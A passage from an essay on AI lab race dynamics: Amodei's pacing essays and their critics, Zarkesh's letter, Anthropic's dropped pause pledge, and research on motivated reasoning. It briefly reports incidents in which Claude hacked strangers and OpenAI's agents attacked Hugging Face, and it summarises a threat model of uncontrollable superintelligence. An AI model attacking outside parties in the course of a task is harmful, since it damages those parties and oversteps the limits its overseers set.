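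In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He would not accept that this counts against his earlier work, because he thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. In his view, the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and studying them to make later AI safe would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

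If he is right, what matters is how long people have between the first models worth studying and the first ones that could cause a catastrophe. An early delay would have moved that period later without making it longer. But it would also have given governments more time to write laws. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the AI companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years, so it was "their fault that we have the race condition in the first place". On his view, the companies cited a first premise that they had helped to make true.

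### Whether it matters who leads

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the second premise for superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone. Developers grow these systems by training them and don't understand the results well enough to control the systems' goals. A kind and diligent company's superintelligence would therefore be just as deadly as a reckless company's. Soares and Yudkowsky want governments to agree to stop everyone from building it.

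Amodei answers in his November essay that the danger depends partly on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can look inside the model, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. He objects to the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He believes that people can make the risks very small with the right choices.

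Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that the same approach will work for much more capable ones. In an earlier post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough.

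Whether it matters who leads depends on how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. The leader makes no difference to our survival if the problem is so hard that everyone would fail, or so easy that any competent company would solve it. The argument for a careful leader is strongest if the difficulty is in between, so that a careless company would fail but a careful one would succeed even with competitors trying to catch up. Nobody knows whether the problem is in that range. Amodei also doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, which would be a reason to care who leads even if the technical problem were easy. But that reason is about governments, and it gives an engineer no reason to prefer Anthropic to OpenAI.

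### Every lab's belief in its own care

If Anthropic's staff believe that they are more careful than OpenAI, and OpenAI's staff believe the opposite, at least one group is wrong. If five labs each believe that they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, so someone who knew only this could give their own lab at most a one in five chance of being right. Staff at the lab that is right feel no more certain than staff at the others. People also tend to join the lab whose approach they already trust, so each company fills up with people who think it is the most careful.

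Employees do know more than this. They can compare what the companies have done, although they see their own company's good intentions from close up and mostly read about their competitors' in the news. In an unusually direct public argument about Anthropic's record in October 2026, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, posted nine criticisms, which Mowshowitz lists. Among other things, Calvin criticised deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. He also cited a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration, rather than the model's aims, for incidents in which Claude hacked strangers. Anthropic later retracted it.

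Amodei replied with a list of his own. Anthropic had backed SB 53, a California law on AI safety, when regulation was unpopular. It had put unusually strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed its Mythos model, refused to sell to companies based in China, and given up business with the Pentagon. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the bill and the letter better. Mowshowitz thinks the sacrifices were real but that in several cases other considerations left Anthropic little choice.

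Both lists are accurate as far as anyone has shown, but they don't establish whether Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI, because nobody has made the same two lists for OpenAI. A better test would use outsiders who can see inside several labs. Amodei has proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun to admit them. If all the frontier labs did so, people could rank how careful they are without relying on the labs' assessments of themselves.

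Calvin also objected to Anthropic's remark, after the White House announced its accord on superintelligence, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that this too could have been handled better. In a footnote to his November essay, he says that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not leading. This is a much weaker claim than the remark. If a company in second place can raise standards, staying ahead is an advantage to weigh against other things, including the harm of speeding everyone up.

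### What one more competitor adds to the danger

Suppose the leading company has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and a more careful lab, which would have a 10% chance if it led, is deciding whether to compete. Competing would give the careful lab a 30% chance of taking the lead, and so lower the overall risk from 20% to 17%. But an extra competitor also makes everyone hurry. If the hurry adds more than three percentage points to the risk, whoever leads, the careful lab has made things worse by joining.

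Suppose that four labs reason this way, each believing that it is twice as safe as the company in front, when all of them are equally risky. If each adds two percentage points of risk, each will think it has reduced the risk by about one point, but together they will have raised it from 20% to 28%. The numbers are invented, and real risks don't add up so neatly, but well-meaning people could produce this result without making an arithmetic error.

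Defenders of Anthropic can point out that it did not start the current AI boom. Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the technology was. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime. Several labs are also only months apart, so removing one would slow the others less than it would in a race between two.

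Amodei admits that there is a "real tension" here, since a leading company can pull others upwards with more force but "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz says that Anthropic induces its competitors to race to the top and to superintelligence at the same time. If he is right that Anthropic's "top" is still far from adequate, the improvement in standards would not justify the acceleration. The defence that Anthropic was a small addition to a crowded field is also weaker now than it was in 2022, because its faster progress gives competitors more to match. According to 新浪科技's *研究者离职后公开信爆火* (2026), the evaluators at METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

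Something similar had happened before Anthropic existed. According to Hao, Amodei argued in 2019 that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that it would have time to work on safety before competitors caught up. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. Researchers at Google, DeepMind, Meta and several Chinese companies saw what the model could do and asked for the resources to build their own, so OpenAI's attempt to gain time also encouraged competitors to pursue the same technology.

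### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to work on models that operate computers, and later led a team that built tools for its researchers. About three months after resigning, he published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), in which he explains that he "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed". He does not accuse anyone of bad faith. He believes that Anthropic chooses altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world, and he thinks the trouble follows from this.

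If people think their company is more likely than its competitors to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. This makes it easier to justify compromising on safety to remain at the frontier, and harder to get approval for anything that might make the company fall behind. Zarkesh uses this to explain how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually, he says, its people came to think that pushing towards recursive self-improvement was desirable.

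He gives two recent examples of safety policies that gave way to competitive pressure. The first is the dropped pledge to pause. The second is Anthropic's decision, later reversed, to stop offering zero data retention, under which an AI company keeps no record of what a business customer sends it. Zarkesh does not explain how ending the option would improve safety, but presumably a company that keeps records can search them for misuse.

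The most original part of the letter is about how the argument affects people's opinions of their competitors. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it does not trust others to lead, so its staff have a reason to keep thinking badly of the others, especially Altman. The more charitable they become, Zarkesh writes, "the harder it becomes to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds". In the calculation above, suppose that the leading company improves and its chance of causing a disaster falls from 20% to 12%. Everyone is safer, but the benefit of competing with it falls from three points to 0.6. If the careful lab adds two points of danger by hurrying everyone, it now does more harm than good. Evidence that a rival has become safer therefore weakens the case that the staff have built their careers on. In the race models, this is a reason for enmity to stay high.

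Zarkesh had been proud of his work and found it unsettling to think that it might have made the world worse. That possibility became harder for him to dismiss as Anthropic's competitors came to share its worries. He had already called Anthropic's culture a "hive mind" while he worked there, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), but he didn't recognise how distorted his own judgement had become until he left. He spent three months in hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, safety researchers and journalists, and decided that he had been too pessimistic about Altman. He urges his former colleagues to talk to people outside the company too.

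He also thinks Anthropic has done damage outside the company. By his account, it has accelerated the race by pushing the frontier, giving Chinese companies strong models to learn from through distillation, and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. Its hawkish attitude to China and to its competitors has made cooperation harder. 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026) adds that he had once expected Anthropic to be the adult in the room when AGI came, with the standing to unite the industry as its predictions came true. Many of them did, but by then the company had turned its most important peers into opponents. He argues that a company that has alienated the people it hoped to influence will find it hard to lead by example.

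Zarkesh also gives Anthropic a lot of credit for its alignment research, its work on regulation, its outside evaluators and its decision to delay training. He no longer thinks the case for its existence has to depend on a low opinion of anyone else. He mainly asks that Amodei and Altman spend more time talking to each other. Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026).

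The letter describes an incentive convincingly but gives few examples of people acting on it. Zarkesh doesn't report a meeting where somebody ignored good news about OpenAI because it was inconvenient. His own change of mind is open to the same suspicion, since a person who has given up a job at Anthropic has a reason to believe that the other labs aren't so bad, and employees of those labs had a reason to make a good impression on him.

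Other evidence does support his claim that the low opinion exists. Heath (2026), a technology journalist, saw "clear, abject disdain" for Altman in the staff memo by Amodei that leaked in March. But Amodei and his co-founders worked with Altman for years before they left, and they may have judged him correctly. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei also wrote that it would be a mistake to treat this as one company's failure, and that similar though less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. He probably would not have written that if he badly needed OpenAI to look reckless.

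### The dropped pledge

The last premise is the easiest to test, because it is about what a company does. In its original scaling policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors were doing. In February 2026 it removed that promise. Under the revised policy, quoted by Axios, Anthropic will delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

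That wording closely matches the argument that a company with a lead has time to pause, while one without a lead would only be handing first place to somebody else. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that month that it would not have helped anyone for Anthropic to stop training while competitors went ahead. Amodei later defended the change, telling Calvin it was necessary for flexibility.

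But American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei wrote in November, so one may seldom have a significant lead. Competitors are also likely to be closest when everybody is moving fastest, which is when a pause would be most useful. And Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a lead. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She thinks its policies have always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm that chatbots do now.

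The episode also matters for the race to the top. If other companies copied Anthropic's policy in 2023 because Anthropic had one, they could also follow Anthropic in retreating from it.

### Six weeks in November

On November 30, nine months after Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining a model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. He said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on advancing the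 frontier to alignment and related projects.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If the nearest competitor is three months behind, six weeks is half the lead. The financial cost of the delay is harder to estimate. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic had raised $81 billion on the stock market eleven days earlier, in the largest public offering on record. Its shares then jumped on news of the delay, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, or that a reputation for caution was worth more than six weeks.

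The delay probably had little effect on the rest of the world. It applied only to Anthropic, and the labs were so close in capability that a competitor who kept training could soon build whatever Anthropic had put off.

This supports Kaplan's view that a company pausing alone achieves little. But if a leader gains little time by using up its lead, it also had less reason to want the lead. A lead may still help persuade others to slow down, which is how Amodei now mostly uses it. In his November essay he proposed that all developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. 新浪科技 notes that Anthropic has started doing this alone, with a 14-day wait. The difference roughly indicates how much more restraint the company would accept if its competitors did too.

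Commenting on an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". The November delay was ad hoc in this sense, because Anthropic chose when to start it and how long it would last, and could have ended it without breaking a promise.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

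On November 22 OpenAI published figures that labs normally guard closely. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. Pachocki suggested that the labs combine perplexity with other tests in a common scale, and that developers be required to show that their monitoring and safeguards are good enough before taking a model past certain points on it. Altman and Brockman made a similar case for limits on November 30, the day of Amodei's essay.

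Zarkesh called the disclosure "a true olive branch" because OpenAI gave up the information with no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. He admitted that the measure might also suit OpenAI, and that it gives little indication of how much harm a model can do after further training and added safeguards. The response bothered him. Amodei gave OpenAI's measure one approving sentence in an essay of more than 4,000 words. According to 新浪科技, Zarkesh also complained that Altman and Brockman did not mention Anthropic's proposals or its recent concessions.

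Zarkesh accepted that Amodei might have legitimate doubts about using perplexity this way. He wrote that there would be reasonable arguments against almost any mechanism, and that even Anthropic might find it hard to separate those arguments from its competitive interests.

OpenAI's proposal is a weaker test of the last premise than Anthropic's delay. OpenAI gave away information, but it would slow down only if others did. It had also lost its commercial lead by then, so it had an interest in limits on the company in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had made the opposite complaint in September, pointing out that Amodei was asking for a slower race while Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had described similar timing in June, when Anthropic called for a slowdown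 days after it reportedly filed to go public.

These suspicions are reasonable, but a critic can find a selfish motive for a company in any position, such as protecting its lead or stopping a rival from extending one. It is more informative to ask what a company would lose if others accepted its proposal, and whether it has already done any of what it proposes. Karpf argues that the industry should not be setting its own pace at all.

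### Working at a lab without accepting the argument

People can join a safety-minded lab without believing all five premises. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design Claude's character. Someone in such a job could think that the race is a disaster and that Anthropic has made it worse, and still expect their work to make Claude safer. They only need to believe that without them, Anthropic would carry on and do the job less well.

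An individual's case for working at Anthropic is much easier to make than the company's own case. It may justify working on Claude's character, but not on making Claude more capable so that Anthropic stays ahead. It also has its own symmetry problem, because a thousand employees can each reason correctly that the company would continue without them, although it could not continue if they all left.

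### When the rival turned out to have no bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the atomic bomb, is the hardest historical case for critics of the argument, because the argument's premises were so plausible then. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, and Germany had a uranium programme. If Hitler had been the only leader with a bomb, the result would have been catastrophic. Critics can't easily say that the physicists who joined the project in 1942 or 1943 were fooling themselves.

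Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, came to Los Alamos even though he hated the idea of an atomic bomb. He reasoned that the only way to stop Hitler using one was to be able to threaten him with another. Late in 1944 James Chadwick, who led the British scientists there, told him that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans had given up their bomb project. Rotblat asked to leave and left on Christmas Eve. He is usually described as the only scientist to quit the project for reasons of conscience.

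In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1985), Rotblat recalled why his colleagues stayed. The most common reason was curiosity, since they wanted to see whether the bomb would work before they argued about its use. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to leave the moral questions to somebody else. Richard Feynman, who also worked on the bomb, said in a 1981 BBC interview that he had joined because of the danger from Germany and did not reconsider when Germany was defeated.

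Many of the colleagues who stayed had come because of the threat of a German bomb, yet hardly anyone changed course when that threat disappeared. They were not necessarily wrong to stay, since the war with Japan was real and a person can start a job for one reason and continue it for another good one. But their case shows that an argument about a rival can get people to start a project without being the reason they continue.

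The labs' position is harder in one respect, because there is always another rival. Altman's was Google. Amodei's was OpenAI, and now there is also China. If one competitor became trustworthy, a lab's leaders could name another. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but that condition concerns the technology. He has not said what Anthropic would have to learn about a competitor to stop trying to lead. OpenAI's charter did contain a condition about competitors. Rotblat had one too, and his was easier to apply because it depended on whether a German bomb existed and did not require him to judge how careful the Germans were.

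His departure did not noticeably delay the bombs that American aircrews dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki the following August. He was one physicist among thousands, and his colleagues could have told him when he left that he was replaceable.

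## How belief in a great cause can affect judgement

Shaya Zarkesh came to think that working at Anthropic had distorted his judgement. Critics who never worked at a lab make broader claims of this kind. They say that people who believe in a great cause excuse the harm they do for it, silence doubts about it, neglect people who are suffering now, and start to see their leaders as saviours. Critics often treat these charges as one, but the evidence for each is different, and one can be true of a company even if the others are not.

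### Excusing harm

On June 18, 2016, Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice-president, posted a memo to staff called "The Ugly". The Next Web's *Top Facebook exec defended data collection in leaked 2016 memo* (2018) prints it in full. Bosworth wrote that connecting people might help someone find love or prevent a suicide. It might also lead to a death through bullying, or "maybe someone dies in a terrorist attack coordinated on our tools". Facebook connected people anyway, he wrote, because it believed in this so deeply that it treated anything that connected more people more often as "*de facto* good". He concluded that this justified all the company's work on growth, including its "questionable contact importing practices" and whatever it might one day have to do in China.

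Bosworth's memo treats every new connection as good by definition rather than weighing the good ones against the bad, so no number of deaths could show that a growth tactic had gone too far. Vanian (2021), in *Meet Facebook's new tech chief Andrew 'Boz' Bosworth*, reads the memo differently, as a claim that the good connections far outweigh the bad ones. That would have been a fairly ordinary argument, since governments build motorways knowing that people will die on them. On competition, Bosworth argued that the products that win are the ones everyone uses, not the best ones.

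The memo leaked in March 2018, during the scandal over Facebook users' data. Bosworth said that he hadn't agreed with it even when he wrote it and had wanted to start a debate. According to BuzzFeed News' *Zuckerberg Says He Strongly Disagrees With "The Ugly" Memo*, Mark Zuckerberg said that he and most people at Facebook had strongly disagreed with it and had "never believed the ends justify the means." Both men were dealing with a crisis, so their statements deserve some suspicion. A former employee, whose recollection is more useful, told BuzzFeed that the memo was one of Bosworth's least popular posts and that some colleagues had never forgiven him. People who had heard for years that connecting the world was good could still tell that he had gone too far. Facebook still made him chief technology officer in 2021.

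A cause as large as human survival makes this reasoning more tempting, but enormous stakes are no more a reason for ruthlessness than for caution. About eight billion people are alive, so lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. Someone could use that figure to excuse a product that killed a few hundred people, if it helped the right company stay ahead. But if rushing the product out raises the chance of extinction by one in a million, it causes 8,000 deaths on average, on top of the few hundred. Nobody can estimate either effect to within one in a million.

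### Cheating for other people

In *Cheating More When the Spoils Are Split* (2011), Scott Wiltermuth ran four experiments in which people could gain by overstating their performance on a task. They overstated it more when they would share the gain with another person, even an anonymous stranger, than when they would keep all of it. In three of the experiments, sharing the gain also made the lie seem less unethical to them.

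Margarita Leib and colleagues later pooled 87,771 decisions by 10,923 participants in experiments where people could cheat together (*Collaborative Dishonesty*, 2021). People lied more when their partners lied, and lying increased as a task went on. They lied less when it would harm a third party. The analysis doesn't repeat Wiltermuth's comparison between cheating alone and cheating for two, but its findings fit his explanation that helping someone else makes dishonesty easier to excuse.

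The finding about third parties limits how far these experiments apply to a company like Facebook. A participant who takes a few extra dollars from a research budget hurts nobody in particular, whereas Bosworth was writing about people dying. The experiments are more relevant to smaller offences, such as rounding up a test result to help the team.

In two surveys for *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (2010), Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell asked employees whether they would, for instance, misrepresent the truth to make their organisation look good. Employees who identified strongly with their employer were more willing to do such things if they also believed strongly in returning favours. They may have expected the company to reward them, a less noble motive than devotion to a cause.

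*Relaxing Moral Reasoning to Win* (2016), by Mo Chen, Chao Chen and Oliver Sheldon, is closer to the situation at the labs. In surveys and an experiment with imagined scenarios, conducted in China and the United States, people who identified with their organisation found more excuses for unethical acts that would help it. The connection was stronger among employees who saw more competition in their industry. This suggests that a shared mission and a race could be worse together than either alone. However, these studies rely on what people say they do or would do, and none compares a company that hopes to save the world with one that has an ordinary commercial aim.

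### Silencing doubt

Theranos, a Californian company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, promised to run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. According to John Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* (2018), Holmes told her staff that its miniLab device was "the most important thing humanity has ever built" and that anyone who did not believe this should leave. The technology did not do what she claimed, and Theranos used its own machines for only about a dozen kinds of test and ran most of the others on equipment bought from other companies. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors, and a judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison.

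Holmes told doubters to leave, which made doubt a reason to resign rather than a reason to check the device. A company that does this may look unanimous without having persuaded anybody, and its chief executive will hear less bad news.

Even so, some Theranos employees had doubts. Tyler Shultz complained to Holmes in 2014 that the company was ignoring failed quality checks. Her deputy, Sunny Balwani, replied with contempt, and Shultz resigned. Erika Cheung, who worked in the laboratory, also resigned and later wrote to the federal regulator. Both were recent graduates who had joined because Holmes's vision excited them, so believing in the cause had not stopped them from noticing problems. Like the zookeepers with a strong sense of calling, they may have objected sooner because they took the purpose seriously.

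Fear probably silenced more people at Theranos than belief did. The company kept departments apart, required confidentiality agreements and used lawyers to pressure former employees it suspected of talking to Carreyrou. Belief may have done more damage on the board, where George Shultz, a former US Secretary of State, sided with Holmes against his grandson Tyler.

Anthropic also selects staff partly for their beliefs, but its employees have much more freedom to speak. Evan Hubinger, for example, kept his job after publicly agreeing with Jacob Coxon about the danger. It is fairer to compare whether employees can question the claim that their company most needs to be true. At Theranos, the claim was that the tests were accurate. At Anthropic, it is probably that the world is better off with the company in the race. Staff can discuss whether AI is dangerous as much as they like, but Zarkesh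 waited until he had left to publish his doubts about the benefit of Anthropic's participation.

Critics often call this groupthink. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term in the 1970s to describe close-knit groups whose members want agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives. The theory is weaker than its fame suggests. Janis relied mainly on case studies of fiascos, such as the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961, and he knew how they had ended when he chose them. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller reviewed the research in *Beyond Fiasco* (1993) and did not find convincing support for his model. In 1998 Roderick Kramer re-examined two of Janis's main cases, Cuba and the Vietnam War, using records that had since become public. He concluded that political calculation explained Kennedy's and Johnson's decisions better than a wish for harmony did. Groups do sometimes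 suppress dissent, but calling a lab a case of groupthink adds little to the observation that its staff agree, and they may agree because they are right.

### Wanting a conclusion to be true

The research on motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome, is much stronger. Its classic statement is Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). (Gideon Kunda, who studied the engineers at Tech, is a different scholar.) She argued that people can't believe whatever they like, because they also want to think of themselves as objective. So they search their memory for facts and rules that would justify the conclusion they want, without noticing that the search is one-sided. If they can't find a respectable justification, they accept the unwelcome conclusion.

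In one of her own studies, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced by it than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the risks as minor. In a later study, readers with a reason to reject a piece of research still recognised which parts of its method were strong, but rated those parts as less strong than other readers did.

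Most of the later evidence comes from studies of politics. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments with over 18,000 participants, who typically judged information that either suited their party or didn't. The average correlation between suiting the party and getting a favourable judgement was 0.245, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one, so the bias was real but far from total. It was about the same for liberals and conservatives.

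These experiments have a weakness that matters for the labs, which is that they don't separate what people want to be true from what they already believe. The two usually coincide, and it can be reasonable to doubt a study that contradicts everything else one knows. Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, separated them before the 2016 US presidential election by asking 900 people whom they wanted to win and whom they expected to win. Participants changed their forecasts more when new evidence favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not it matched what they had expected. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, describe a newer experiment that found that both desires and earlier beliefs influenced people's judgements. They think it is often still unclear which of the two explains a particular judgement.

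Hutmacher and colleagues also report that motivated reasoning is most common when information is ambiguous. A safety tester who hopes to release a model will probably not ignore a clear failure. But many results are unclear, and the tester may ask for a second run if the first result looks bad and accept the first result if it looks good. This would favour release even though each request was sensible and no one lied.

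Intelligence may not offer much protection against biased judgement. Dan Kahan and colleagues reported in 2017 that people who were good with numbers were more likely than others to misread data about gun control in favour of their own politics. A larger preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) did not find this. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, reproduced the effect with 746 western Europeans and data about immigration, though the more numerate participants did not become more polarised. These mixed results don't justify assuming that brilliant researchers are either immune to the problem or especially prone to it.

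It is also hard to say what lab employees want to be true. Hardly anyone wants AI to kill everybody, so wishful thinking doesn't easily explain the belief that it might. But it is flattering to think that one's work matters more than anyone else's. Employees are more obviously tempted to believe that their own model is safe enough and that their own company is good for the world. Hutmacher and colleagues suggest that people are more biased about beliefs that are a larger part of their identity, and for many people at Anthropic, the company's purpose is a large part of theirs.

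The experiment on desires and earlier beliefs also suggests a remedy. Some participants had to judge a study's quality before they knew its results. A lab could likewise ask its reviewers to approve a safety test's design and write down what would count as failing before anyone runs the test.

### Neglecting present harms

*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 Nature editorial excerpted by the AI Now Institute, makes two main objections to talk of extinction. The first is that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete for it, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominates the debate while other communities are left out.

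Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres go further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They argue that the drive to build AGI comes from the overlapping movements the acronym stands for, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and they trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, summarises their argument that such thinking ranks people by intelligence and treats present suffering as immaterial compared with a far future containing enormous numbers of simulated people.

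Emily Bender, a linguist, adds harms that are close to the labs' own work. AI companies depend on people who label data and rate answers, typically for very low pay and without secure jobs, and Bender argues that the companies benefit when customers credit the software instead of these workers. She also considers the systems a "parlor trick" that exploits people's habit of imagining a mind behind fluent language. That view is hard to reconcile with agents that finish hours of skilled programming, but her complaint about labour would hold even if the models were intelligent, because that wouldn't raise the workers' pay.

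Gebru and Torres's history can't establish what an engineer at OpenAI believes today, since people often adopt an idea without sharing the other beliefs of those who developed it. Their argument about the far future also fits some lab employees badly. Hubinger fears that AI could kill everyone within a decade, which is a worry about people alive now, including data workers.

The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replied to *Nature* by asking why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. He holds that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we take it seriously. He called *Nature*'s dismissal of the danger "little short of reckless", particularly because leading scientists in the field were among those worried. He accepted that time and money are limited, but thought this was a reason to study the risks together.

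Experiments support Price's side as far as the public is concerned. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered studies with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants thought present harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

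One result gives the critics some support. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest study, such readers rated it 0.11 points higher, so the earlier result may have been chance.

However, the critics are mostly worried about governments and companies, and reading five headlines is very different from working for years at a lab. A government office has a fixed number of staff, so it can't add a concern as easily as an individual can. Noema's essay points out that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour but kept its firmest obligations for the largest models, and that Britain set up a taskforce devoted to extreme risks. These examples show where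 officials put their effort, but not that they would have protected warehouse workers from surveillance if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Computing power and researchers' time are scarce inside a lab, so work on distant dangers could displace other safety work, but it has also gone short of resources itself. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on the control of superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, and Fortune reported that year that the team had never received the promised computing power. This suggests that products compete with both kinds of safety work more than the two compete with each other. Labs don't publish budgets detailed enough to show whether that is true elsewhere.

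### Seeing leaders as saviours

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei himself warned that it is dangerous to see companies as shaping the world unilaterally, or to see practical technological goals in religious terms. He disliked how many AI company leaders and others talk about the world after AGI, as if it were their mission to bring it about single-handedly "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He gave this as one reason he had said so little in public about AI's benefits.

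Amodei may have changed since then, or he may not control how others see him, including the investor who compared him to a religious leader. Someone who regularly speaks to a whole company about the fate of humanity will probably attract some devotion even if he discourages it.

Noema's essay makes the harsher accusation that executives gain from warning of catastrophe, because it casts them as humanity's "reluctant guardians", whom society needs and so must fund and leave alone. The essay's best example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman because it doubted his candour. The company had recruited its employees with talk of saving humanity, yet most of them signed a letter threatening to leave unless he came back. The essay concludes that the affair was about profit. Many employees did stand to gain from a share sale that his dismissal put at risk. But some may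 have signed because they thought the board had handled things badly or saw Altman as essential to the mission, and we can't tell from the letter which reason mattered most.

Research on chief executives gives some idea of how self-importance affects a company. In *It's All about Me* (2007), Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick studied 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software firms. They estimated narcissism indirectly, from things like the size of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report and how often he said "I" in interviews. More narcissistic executives made more and larger acquisitions, and their firms' results varied more but were no better or worse on average. Shareholders who own many companies can tolerate this variation, but it is dangerous if one bad result could be a catastrophe for everyone. However, narcissism is different from believing that one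 has a duty to protect humanity, which a humble person could also believe.

A related worry is that people who have done good feel entitled to do harm, which psychologists call moral licensing. Noema's essay implies something similar when it accuses safety teams of giving moral cover to companies that are moving fast. Much of the evidence for licensing, which once looked impressive, has not held up. In a well-known 2001 experiment, men who had first had the chance to reject blatantly sexist statements were more willing to say that a job suited a man. The effect was large, at 0.87 standard deviations, but a later replication across many laboratories found an effect of 0.14.

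*Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used 932 participants to repeat another experiment from the same 2001 article. Some participants first chose a job candidate from a group in which the outstanding applicant was a woman or a black man. The theory predicts that they would then feel freer to express a preference for men or for white people for a different job. The effect was close to zero for race and clearly opposite to the prediction for sex.

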